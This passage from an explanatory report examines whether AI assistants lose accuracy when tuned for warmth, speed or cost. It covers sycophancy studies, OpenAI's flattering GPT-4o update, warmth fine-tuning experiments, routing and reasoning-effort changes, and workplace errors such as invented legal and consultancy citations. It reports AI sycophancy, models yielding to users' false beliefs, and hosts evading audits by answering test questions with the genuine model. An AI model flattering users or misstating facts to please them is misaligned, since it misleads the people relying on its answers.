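Unsupported claims tripled and admissions of ignorance nearly vanished. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal belief from the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" when asked directly. They concluded that the training had weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims more than it had damaged the beliefs themselves. The model appears to have kept information that it did not use in its answers, like the models that guess despite having a usable signal of doubt.

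The model is small and old, and the reward was deliberately one-sided. Commercial developers combine satisfaction with other signals, including correctness. Those signals can still be too weak to offset the reward for approval, as OpenAI found in one case in April 2025.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 April and started to withdraw it four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy. OpenAI had first blamed too much attention to short-term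 feedback, in a statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

The checks before release failed. Automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. It also didn't announce the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

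This is a first-hand account of a production model going wrong in part because people liked its answers. It does not strictly prove a silent trade, because OpenAI published no error rates for the two versions, so outsiders can't tell how many more answers were wrong. OpenAI also made several changes at once, so the effect of user feedback alone is unknown. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has misled people in production. They distinguish it from training on the judgements of hired annotators, who have less reason to reward an answer for pleasing them.

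### Five models that learned to sound warm

A developer can also change an assistant's tone directly, without collecting ratings. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested how this affects accuracy. They asked GPT-4o to make the assistant's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations sound warmer while preserving the meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. This method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate examples, and firms often use it to give an assistant a house style.

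The warm models made more errors on all four tests. On average, the chance of a wrong answer rose by 7.43 percentage points.

| Test | Subject | Rise in errors, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Requests that invite conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

The figures in the table are a better guide to the typical effect than the abstract's range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is higher than any of these averages. The university's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), gives the same range as a percentage. The table's figures leave out refusals and admissions of not knowing, except on the conspiracy test, where a refusal counted as correct. They are therefore mostly shares of the answers given, and do not show whether warmth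 changed how often the models abstained.

In the press release's example of such an error, a user who had given no opinion asked whether the Apollo moon landings were real. The original model answered yes, while the warm model answered that opinions differed.

The warm models made even more errors when the question included a wrong answer that the user favoured, 11 points more than the originals. When the user expressed sadness, the gap on plain questions grew from 7.43 to 11.9 points, but it shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. An anxious employee who writes to an enterprise assistant, "I think I've missed the sick-pay deadline, haven't I?" is expressing both a feeling and a belief.

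Ibrahim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of warmth from other effects of retraining. The warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters against 877, and short answers contained more errors, but after adjusting for length, the effect of warmth on the error rate fell only to 6.99 points. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. If retraining alone had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too.

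The warm models scored about the same as the originals on two standard capability tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on broad knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A firm that checked a friendlier version against these two benchmarks would in most cases have found nothing wrong.

### Was it the warmth or the retraining?

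Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They point out that the best control for warm training is training on the same conversations with the original replies. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone suited the subject. They also made a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three models on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, calculated from their rounded scores.

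| Training data | Original tone | Warm | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversations | −6.3 points | −5.9 points | −5.8 points |
| Examples resembling the tests | Not tested | −0.6 points | −1.9 points |

Models trained on general conversations lost about six points whatever the tone. When the training examples suited the task, even the warm version lost almost nothing. Shi and colleagues conclude that the mismatch between training data and task causes most of the loss, because training on long chats makes models worse at short factual questions.

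This seriously challenges the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on the three largest of their models, where it worked, but not on Llama-8b, the one that also lost general knowledge. Any retraining may damage small models more easily, and Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues asked for free-text answers, whereas Shi and colleagues used multiple choice for TruthfulQA and MedQA, which gives a warm model less room to soften an answer. Sycophancy was almost impossible to compare, because the three small models sided with the user in 94–96% of cases before any retraining.

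Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth itself does harm. On a test of honesty under pressure, which checks whether a model contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, warm training on the suitable examples lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points. Training with a matched tone did less harm to two of them and improved the third. However, the test has only 125 items, and the pattern is not consistent, since on the general conversations the warm versions were more honest than those trained on the original replies.

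Instructions allow a cleaner comparison because they change the tone without retraining. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 73% to 62%. The scoring requires a match with the known answer, so it may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their chatty wording. An instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts produced the best TriviaQA score of all the prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the general instruction to be warm halved the medical reasoning score but raised the mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt encouraged step-by-step work. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training for warmth.

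The two studies are evidence that training for warmth makes some models less accurate in some conditions, and that retraining on unsuitable data separately reduces accuracy. A firm that fine-tunes an assistant on friendly chat transcripts may see both effects. It can distinguish them by training a second version on the same transcripts without the friendly rewriting.

### Newer models under pressure

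The five models in the Oxford experiment date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the warm training on the leading models of late 2026. Tests on newer models have instead varied the instructions or the user's behaviour.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested GPT-5.4-mini with no assigned personality and with each of three personalities set in its instructions. They measured its knowledge with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They then asked it questions from TruthfulQA while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

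| Instruction | MMLU-Pro accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy after pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| None | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Be supportive, disagree gently | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Agree and validate | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The same model answered correctly between 9% and 82% of the time, depending on a paragraph of instructions. In a separate experiment, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default version, which had no instruction. They rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default, which already agreed with users most of the time.

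Both user ratings and MMLU-Pro would therefore lead a firm to choose the default over the accuracy-first version, and the firm would lose 22 points of accuracy whenever users pushed back. But the people in the experiment were discussing matters of opinion, such as a four-day working week, and never saw the TruthfulQA answers. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether users would knowingly prefer a wrong answer, or whether users rated the accuracy-first version lower because it disagreed with them or because it sounded brusque. In a second task, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

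In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) argue that many tests count any acknowledgement of a user's feelings as sycophancy, and so push developers towards cold models. Their own test checks whether a model can be accurate and kind at once. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user sends five messages and adapts the pressure to the model's replies. An AI judge scores separately whether the model keeps to the evidence and whether it responds properly to what the user has shared. A model can do both without agreeing with the user. For example, it can accept that a team leader is frustrated about a missed deadline and still say that nothing proves a colleague missed it on purpose. The eight leading models they tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, and became cold or dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first.

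The link varies a good deal between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave agreeable and disagreeable personalities to 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Agreeableness clearly increased sycophancy in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but in some other models it had no effect or reduced sycophancy. A supplier's result for one model is therefore weak evidence about another.

### From warmth to fluency

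Warmth differs from fluency: a warm answer expresses sympathy and avoids contradiction, but a fluent answer can be unfriendly. The warm models in the Oxford experiment wrote shorter answers than the originals, so their answers may have been less complete, and to that extent less fluent. Sycophancy also requires a user with a wrong belief, and a model writing a smoother summary of a contract has no such belief to agree with.

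None of these experiments changed fluency while holding tone, content and everything else constant, so the claim that fluency itself causes errors rests on analogy so far. Anand and colleagues isolated style better than most, but did not grade whether the answers were true. A direct test would train one version of a model on replies edited to read more smoothly and another on the same replies unedited, then grade both versions' accuracy on the same questions.

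The evidence shows that a change meant to affect only how an assistant sounds can make it wrong more often, even while users are content and standard benchmark scores stay flat. Making an assistant friendlier therefore calls for the same before-and-after comparison as introducing a new model. The comparison should include questions in which the user asserts something false, because a reference set of only neutral questions would miss the largest losses in accuracy.

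## Do faster and cheaper settings cost accuracy?

Training for warmth can lower accuracy as a side effect, but measures that save time or money act more directly. They usually remove something meant to make answers right, such as longer reasoning, a larger model or another page of the travel policy. Some of what they remove may not have been helping, in which case removing it doesn't lower accuracy. But an answer written with less work can read just as well as one written with more, so users can't easily tell how much work went into it.

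### Who controls the settings

The model provider, the vendor that builds an assistant on the model, and the firm that buys the assistant can each change some of these settings.

| Setting | How it saves time or money | Who usually controls it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort | The model works through fewer steps before answering | Provider or vendor sets the default; firm or user can sometimes change it | At most a label such as "Medium" |
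| Routing | Software sends some questions to a smaller or faster model | Provider, and in some products the firm's administrators | Often nothing |
| Compression | The host stores the model's parameters less precisely | Whoever runs the model | Nothing |
| Retrieval | The model receives fewer or shorter passages | Vendor or firm | The cited pages, if any, but not the omitted ones |
| Checks | Nothing verifies the answer before it appears | Vendor or firm | A shorter wait |
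| Answer length | An instruction limits the number of words | Provider, vendor or firm | A short answer, but not what is missing from it |

The same model can run with different settings in different products. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, sends the model an effort value with each request. A firm that builds its own assistant on Anthropic's programming interface (API) chooses that value itself, so a new default in Claude Code does not affect the firm's assistant.

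The labels on thinking settings are a poor guide to how much reasoning a model does. In June 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, "Medium" replaced "Thinking Standard" in the menu, and the lowest level, "Thinking Light", disappeared. OpenAI tunes each model separately and warns that thinking time is not comparable between models. Staff who always choose "Medium" may therefore get more or less reasoning after a model change.

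### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers charge for this text, and the user waits while the model writes it. Anthropic explains in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) that longer thinking generally gives better output. In its tests of Claude Code, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" than high effort on most tasks. Anthropic published no error rates for the two levels, so customers cannot tell how much less accurate medium effort is.

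Reasoning helps most when an answer takes several steps, as when DeepSeek-R1 counted letters correctly. Calculating how much leave an employee has left after switching to part-time work in May also takes several steps.

Reasoning is much less useful when the model is missing a fact it needs. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll asked a model to reason before answering questions about stories it had not received, its accuracy stayed close to chance. Reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from guessing either. The reasoning model o4-mini, for example, gave many wrong answers on SimpleQA. Longer reasoning may even do harm when it starts from a bad document. If retrieval supplies last year's travel policy, the model can argue carefully and persuasively for an outdated hotel limit.

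Whether a faster setting is worth its extra errors depends on how much time it saves per question and how far it raises the error rate:

time saved per extra error = time saved per question ÷ rise in error rate

A setting that saves 20 seconds per question but raises the error rate by one percentage point saves about 33 minutes for each additional wrong answer. If a wrong answer about sick pay takes an hour to correct, the faster setting wastes time overall. This calculation also assumes that someone waits for every answer, but many of the AI agents firms have deployed can take minutes over a task without causing trouble.

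Since October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it is still reasoning and add further findings later. This shortens the wait without requiring the model to reason less, but someone who stops reading after the first lines may miss a correction.

### Routing questions to different models

A router is software that decides which model, or how much reasoning, each question gets. In principle it can save money without adding errors. Suppose staff ask 700 easy and 300 hard questions. A small and a large model both get 2% of the easy ones wrong, but on the hard ones the small model is wrong 30% of the time and the large one 10%. If the large model answers everything, 44 answers are wrong. If the router sends exactly the easy questions to the small model, the total is still 44. If it also sends 60 of the hard questions to the small model because they look easy,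 the total rises to 56. A short question about notice periods can be one of these hard questions that look easy.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router that switched ChatGPT to deeper reasoning when a question seemed to need it. The models behind it included a standard version, a faster "mini" version and reasoning versions of both (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said soon afterwards that the router had made GPT-5 perform significantly worse at times (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI promised to improve the router's decisions and to make clear which model was active.

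Yet the router also gave many people more reasoning than they had chosen. According to figures from Altman that The Decoder later cited, it raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching for Free and Go users, who then had to select reasoning themselves. OpenAI cited user choice and feedback that these users preferred the standard chat.

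After that, some hard questions that the router would have caught probably received quick answers. But OpenAI introduced a newer model, GPT-5.2 Instant, on the same day, so the overall error rate may still have fallen. The announcement in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* includes no error rates that would show whether it did.

Business customers have had different arrangements:

- In March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 mini became the fallback for paying users who had used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking. It did not appear in the model menu.
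- Enterprise customers could also choose to send automatically routed questions to this smaller model. A setting listed in June 2026 was called "Redirect Auto Router to Thinking mini". Here the firm itself makes the trade on its employees' behalf.
- Since August 2026, administrators of Enterprise workspaces have been able to set the model and reasoning level with which a new chat starts.
- By late 2026, the fast "Instant" option no longer moved up to more reasoning by itself in most Enterprise workspaces, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* explains. The exception is workspaces configured for specialised medical routing.
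- On the Business plan, by contrast, ChatGPT can add reasoning while the menu still shows "Instant". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* describes a setting called "Higher intelligence" that controls this.

Two firms whose staff both use "Instant" can therefore get different amounts of reasoning for the same question about a contract. The model can also change during the working day, because a user who reaches a limit on reasoning may continue with another available model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

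A faster route can include a safeguard for accuracy. In April 2026, OpenAI introduced "Fast answers", a ChatGPT feature that users can turn off. It responds quickly to common factual questions, but only when it has a high-confidence answer ready. This rule is sensible if the confidence is well calibrated, but outsiders can't judge that from the announcement.

### Fewer pages, fewer checks, shorter answers

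Every passage that retrieval adds to a question makes the request longer and more expensive, so a firm may send fewer or shorter ones. This can reduce accuracy. The re-examination by Chandna and colleagues found that most of the shortened stories in the original experiment apparently lacked the information needed to answer. Readers could not tell this from the answers, because the model still chose one option and argued for it. Few firms would cut a policy document by nine tenths, so the experiment is better evidence of how shortening causes errors than of how much accuracy a firm would be likely to lose.

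Skipping a check can be just as hard to notice. When GPT-5 ran without the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested, its error rate tripled, but a manager tracking only accuracy, speed and cost would have seen all three improve.

A length limit can remove the part of an answer that makes it true. "You can claim a taxi after ten" is wrong if the policy allows it only when no train is running. In the warmth experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, short answers contained more errors, but length explained little of the increase in errors caused by warmth. Better evidence on length limits comes from a change that Anthropic made to a live product and later tested.

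### What went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have published accounts of changes that made their services reason less or perform worse. The table separates intended changes from bugs.

| Service and change | Intended? | Duration | How the problem came to light | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers, corrupted output, compiler fault | No | The longest lasted from 5 August to 4 September 2025 | User reports | Fixes and more sensitive tests |
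| ChatGPT: less time for Standard and Light thinking | Yes | From 10 January 2026 | OpenAI announced it on 4 February | None; OpenAI cut Standard slightly further on 3 February |
| ChatGPT: less time for Extended thinking | No | 10 January to 4 February 2026 | Several people pointed it out | Earlier level restored |
| Claude Code: default effort lowered from high to medium | Yes | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | User reports | Default raised again |
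| Claude Code: old reasoning deleted from conversations | One deletion was intended, repeated deletion was not | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | User reports | Bug fixed |
| Claude Code: limit on answer length | The limit was intended, the loss of quality was not | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Wider tests during the investigation | Limit removed |

Anthropic deliberately lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium, which was one cause of the complaints. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Medium effort shortened the wait and made usage allowances last longer. After more than a month of complaints, Anthropic called the change "the wrong tradeoff". Most users had kept the new default even after it added notices and made the effort control more visible.

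Anthropic writes in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. The two statements are compatible if "model" means the trained network, which stayed the same while the product's new default reduced how much it reasoned. The distinction matters little to a customer. But Anthropic explained the new default in a message inside the program, so the trade was not silent. Users knew they were getting less reasoning, though not how many more errors to expect.

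Before Anthropic published its findings on the complaints, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had pointed to another change. He said that Opus 4.6 introduced "adaptive thinking" in early February, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each task. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the three causes it later identified.

The deletion bug also began as an attempt to save time and money. When a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make the conversation cheaper to resume, but it did so again on every later turn. The model kept working with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause because the bug appeared only in conversations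 that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

The length limit comes closest to a silent trade. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, which helped on hard problems but cost more. Anthropic therefore told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more, and text between tool calls to 25 words. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

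The test removed one line and left the model unchanged, so it is good evidence that the line caused the drop. It is weaker evidence about enterprise assistants in general, because the drop appeared on one evaluation of a programming product. Anthropic also didn't report whether the model gave more wrong answers or completed fewer tasks. It is more worrying for other firms that a well-resourced developer tested a short instruction for weeks and still missed its effect.

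OpenAI's change of January 2026 was harder for users to see. The company lowered Standard and Light thinking because users seemed to prefer faster responses, and lowered Extended thinking by mistake. Its release notes have no entry for 10 January and first mention the change on 4 February. For 25 days, users who selected Extended for a difficult question got less reasoning than before under the same label. This meets two parts of the definition of a silent trade, because the answers came faster and the label did not change. The third part, a higher error rate, is unproven because OpenAI published no accuracy figures.

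An earlier case shows that a provider can catch a bad change quickly if it monitors the right signal. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it. The update was meant to improve response length, but automated monitoring detected more content flags, which warn of possibly unsuitable text. A rise in fluent errors about expenses would not normally trigger these flags.

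### Bugs that nobody chose

Anthropic attributed Claude's faults in summer 2025 to three bugs, not to efforts to save money (InfoQ, *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, 2025). One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, another corrupted the output, and a third affected the software that picks the most probable candidates for the next word. Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

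Some of the resulting errors were easy to see, such as odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder. Other answers were merely worse, because the system picked weaker responses more often than it should have. Anthropic conceded that it had taken too long to notice the problems. In its status report *Model output quality* (2025), it thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate the faults.

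The small share of affected requests helps to explain the delay. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the bug had doubled the error rate on those requests from 5% to 10%, the overall rate would have risen only to 5.8%, and chance alone often shifts the result of a 1,000-question test by 0.8 percentage points. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

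A bug and a deliberate trade-off can have the same effect on an assistant's answers, but they call for different responses from the firm using it. A provider will want to fix a bug once it knows about it, but may defend a faster default as an improvement. The firm then has to choose a higher setting itself or negotiate for one.

### Do all hosts serve the same model?

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and tries to make the answers equivalent on all of them, but it has still had faults that affected only some of the hardware. The problem is greater when separate companies offer a model under the same name. Many hosts sell access to models whose parameters anyone can download, and gateways forward customers' requests to models that others run. Customers can see the model's name and price, but not which software or parameters are in use.

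*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains why a host might serve a different model from the one it advertises. A smaller or compressed model costs less to run, and a busy host may redirect requests to another version to balance the load. A dishonest host could hide the substitution by answering well-known test questions with the genuine model, or by mixing genuine and substitute answers at random.

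Quantization compresses a model by rounding its parameters to fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The saving is attractive because the model keeps its name and most of its behaviour, but the rounding slightly changes the probabilities from which the model picks each word. That may not affect an answer about opening hours, but when the choice is close, it can change which of two figures the model gives, or whether it answers or abstains.

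Auditors can look for such changes from outside. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method in which the auditor sends each prompt to the host only once and runs it many times on a trusted copy of the model. The auditor then scores all the answers and notes where the host's answer ranks. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the host runs the same model and bunch together if it doesn't. The prompts can be ordinary questions, which makes the audit harder for a host to recognise. The researchers tried the method on compressed, retrained and replaced models, and compared it with two established tests on three major public APIs.

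*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a more recent audit method that detected a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on every type of prompt tried. With smaller models, detection depended on the prompt, and one apparent signal turned out to reflect only the length of the answers. The method did not flag small changes in temperature, the setting that controls how much the model varies its wording. This is useful because a host may adjust that setting for legitimate reasons.

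These audits detect differences in wording. They can show that a host's answers come from a different model or a compressed copy, but not whether those answers contain more errors, which is usually what a firm wants to know. A compressed model might do just as well on a firm's questions about travel and sick pay, and the genuine model might do worse if its reasoning is turned down. To find out, the firm needs to run its own reference set on both hosts and grade the answers.

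## What errors have been found in real workplaces?

Firms seldom experiment on an assistant their staff already use, for example by retraining it or shortening its reasoning to measure how the answers change, and they rarely publish the results when they do. Most workplace evidence therefore comes from tests of commercial products, legal disputes, and mistakes that an outsider happened to spot. This evidence leaves little doubt that fluent errors reach clients, courts and medical records. It is much weaker evidence that anyone gave up accuracy for fluency or speed, because it seldom includes a second version of the same assistant for comparison.

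### Legal research tools

Errors are unusually well documented in law, partly because anyone can look up a cited case. In 2024, when some suppliers advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools alongside GPT-4 for *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote more than 200 open-ended questions and registered them before testing, so they could not pick questions afterwards to suit a result. Some questions concerned settled doctrine, others concerned a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise, such as asking why Justice Ginsburg dissented in a case where she had joined the majority.

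An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support its claim. This measure is broader than the error rate because it includes true statements that cite the wrong case. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33% and GPT-4 on 43%. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary by the same team, reports a rate of just over 17% for the third tool, Ask Practical Law AI.

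Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated at nearly the same rate, but Lexis+ AI was more useful. It answered 65% of the questions correctly and with proper support, whereas Ask Practical Law AI refused or gave an incomplete answer to more than 60%. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging about 350 words, compared with about 220 for Lexis+ AI. Magesh and colleagues noted that a longer answer contains more claims that can be false.

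This comparison can't show whether Westlaw's tool gave up accuracy for completeness, because the products differed in their models, documents and instructions as well as in the length of their answers. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, made more errors than these tools, which suggests that retrieval helped. A lawyer who switched from GPT-4 to one of them would probably have received fewer wrong answers, but still far too many to rely on the tool without checking.

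An earlier Stanford study found improvement between generations of general models. *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (LLRX, 2026) lists the study's hallucination rates as 88% for Llama 2, 69% for GPT-3.5 and 58% for GPT-4. The 58% and 43% rates for GPT-4 come from different sets of questions, so they can't be compared to tell whether the model improved.

All these figures are now old. In an April 2026 article, LLRX, an online legal research journal, advised readers to treat the study by Magesh and colleagues with caution because it appeared to have tested older versions of the products. The same article discusses a court case about a tool apparently used after August 2025. One case can show that concern about these tools has continued, but not how often the newer versions are wrong.

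Two later tests are more informative, although neither repeats the original. In October 2025 the testing firm Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products with practising lawyers on about 200 research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. These scores combine accuracy with the quality of the sources and the suitability of the answer for a client, so they aren't strictly accuracy rates. Lexis and Westlaw did not take part.

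In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial, a better design for detecting a trade-off. They gave 127 law students six realistic tasks to do with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a retrieval-based legal tool called Vincent AI, or without AI. Both tools made the students considerably faster on most tasks and generally improved the quality of their work. But students using o1-preview handed in more invented material than those working without AI, while students using Vincent AI handed in about the same amount.

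Participants using o1-preview worked faster and produced better work, but that work also contained more invented material. The study had a proper comparison group, and its result is the closest the legal evidence comes to showing a trade of accuracy for fluency. It doesn't establish one, because the study compared having an assistant with having none, and invented material is only one kind of error. The participants were also students, with no clients waiting for their work. The Vincent AI result matters just as much, since it shows that a tool can save a great deal of time without adding invented material.

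### Summaries, transcripts and extracted data

A summary can be wrong because of what it omits, which makes its errors harder to count than false citations. Early in 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the corporate regulator, had both Llama 2 and members of its staff summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know that AI had written any of the summaries gave the human ones 81% of the available marks and the AI ones 47%.

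Assessors marked the summaries on coherence and length as well as content, and the AI summaries did worse on all of them. The regulator therefore found that the tool was weak overall, rather than fluent but inaccurate. The sample was tiny and the model is long out of date, but the design is still worth copying because the assessors judged human and AI summaries by the same standard without knowing which was which.

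Transcription produces errors that are much harder to see. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, on 13,140 short recordings. It counted phrases or sentences with no counterpart in the audio as hallucinations, but not misheard words. About 1% of the transcripts contained a hallucination. Of these hallucinations, 38% could do harm, for instance by adding violence or a medical detail that nobody had mentioned. Competing services did not produce comparable hallucinations on the same kind of recording.

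Even a 1% rate matters because the invented sentences were grammatical and fitted the surrounding text, so someone who reads the transcript without the recording has almost no chance of noticing them. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that the supplier of a Whisper-based note-taking tool used in hospitals deleted the original audio to protect patients' data. Nobody at those hospitals could have checked a doubtful sentence against the recording later.

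Whisper plausibly trades accuracy for fluency, but this is untested. A model trained to produce natural sentences may well fill a pause with words where an older system would have left a gap, and pauses did make Whisper more likely to invent text. Koenecke and colleagues compared different companies' products, and did not have a less fluent version of Whisper to compare it with.

TechTarget describes a restaurant franchise that needed to extract more than 350 pieces of data from each of 30,000 lease documents a week. It first tried a language model, which recorded some items incorrectly and missed others. TechTarget's account gives no error rate and no comparison with an earlier method. If every lease contained every item, there would be about 10.5 million entries a week, and a 1% error rate would make 105,000 of them wrong. Software can flag the blanks left by missed items, but a wrong rent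 review date looks like a right one, so the firm needs to check a sample of leases by hand to find out how often such errors occur.

### Customer service

In the best-known customer service case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its reply linked to a page with the real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. When the airline refused to pay, Moffatt brought a claim for a small sum before the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia.

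In February 2024, the tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another.

The case is important for liability but provides little evidence about whether assistants trade accuracy for fluency, because it concerns one wrong answer and the decision does not compare the chatbot with any earlier version. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the tribunal did not examine how the software worked.

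*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) used far more data and had contrasting results. The researchers followed 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different groups at different times, which let them compare workers with and without it over the same period. The assistant suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least experienced gained most.

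Workers got faster here with no sign of a loss in quality. The share of problems they resolved did not fall, and customers' ratings hardly changed. This counts against the idea that faster work must mean worse answers, but neither measure is the same as accuracy. Moffatt's conversation could have counted as a success under such measures. The workers could also discard a bad suggestion before it reached the customer, a safeguard that disappears when a firm lets the assistant reply directly.

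### Consultants' reports with invented references

In July 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Deloitte wrote the review for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited academic works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment.

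A corrected version, published in October, disclosed the use of GPT-4o and listed 127 references instead of 141. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The government department said the corrections did not affect the substance of the review or its recommendations. Even if that is true, readers who cannot trust the references cannot check the rest of the review in the normal way.

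The following month a newspaper in Newfoundland and Labrador found false citations in a health workforce plan that the Canadian province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million to produce. Deloitte stood by the plan's recommendations and said it had used AI only for a small number of citations.

Unlike an ordinary slip, an invented reference makes a report look better researched than it is. In Naboulsi's experiment with open models, post-training sharply raised the rate of invented references, which suggests a possible mechanism. Neither Deloitte case includes a version written without AI or a record of the time the consultants saved. The cases show that fluent errors passed a large firm's review, but not whether the firm's errors had become more frequent.

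The public record of AI mistakes contains many false citations, partly because outsiders can prove those errors. Rudge could identify a non-existent book because he knew the field and could search for it. A misread table or an unsupported estimate in the same report would have been much harder for an outsider to spot.

### Current models on real office tasks

The leading models of late 2026 perform far better than those in most of the studies above. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has tested them on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a first round in October in which six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results on the criteria it would apply to an employee. A score of 100% means Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

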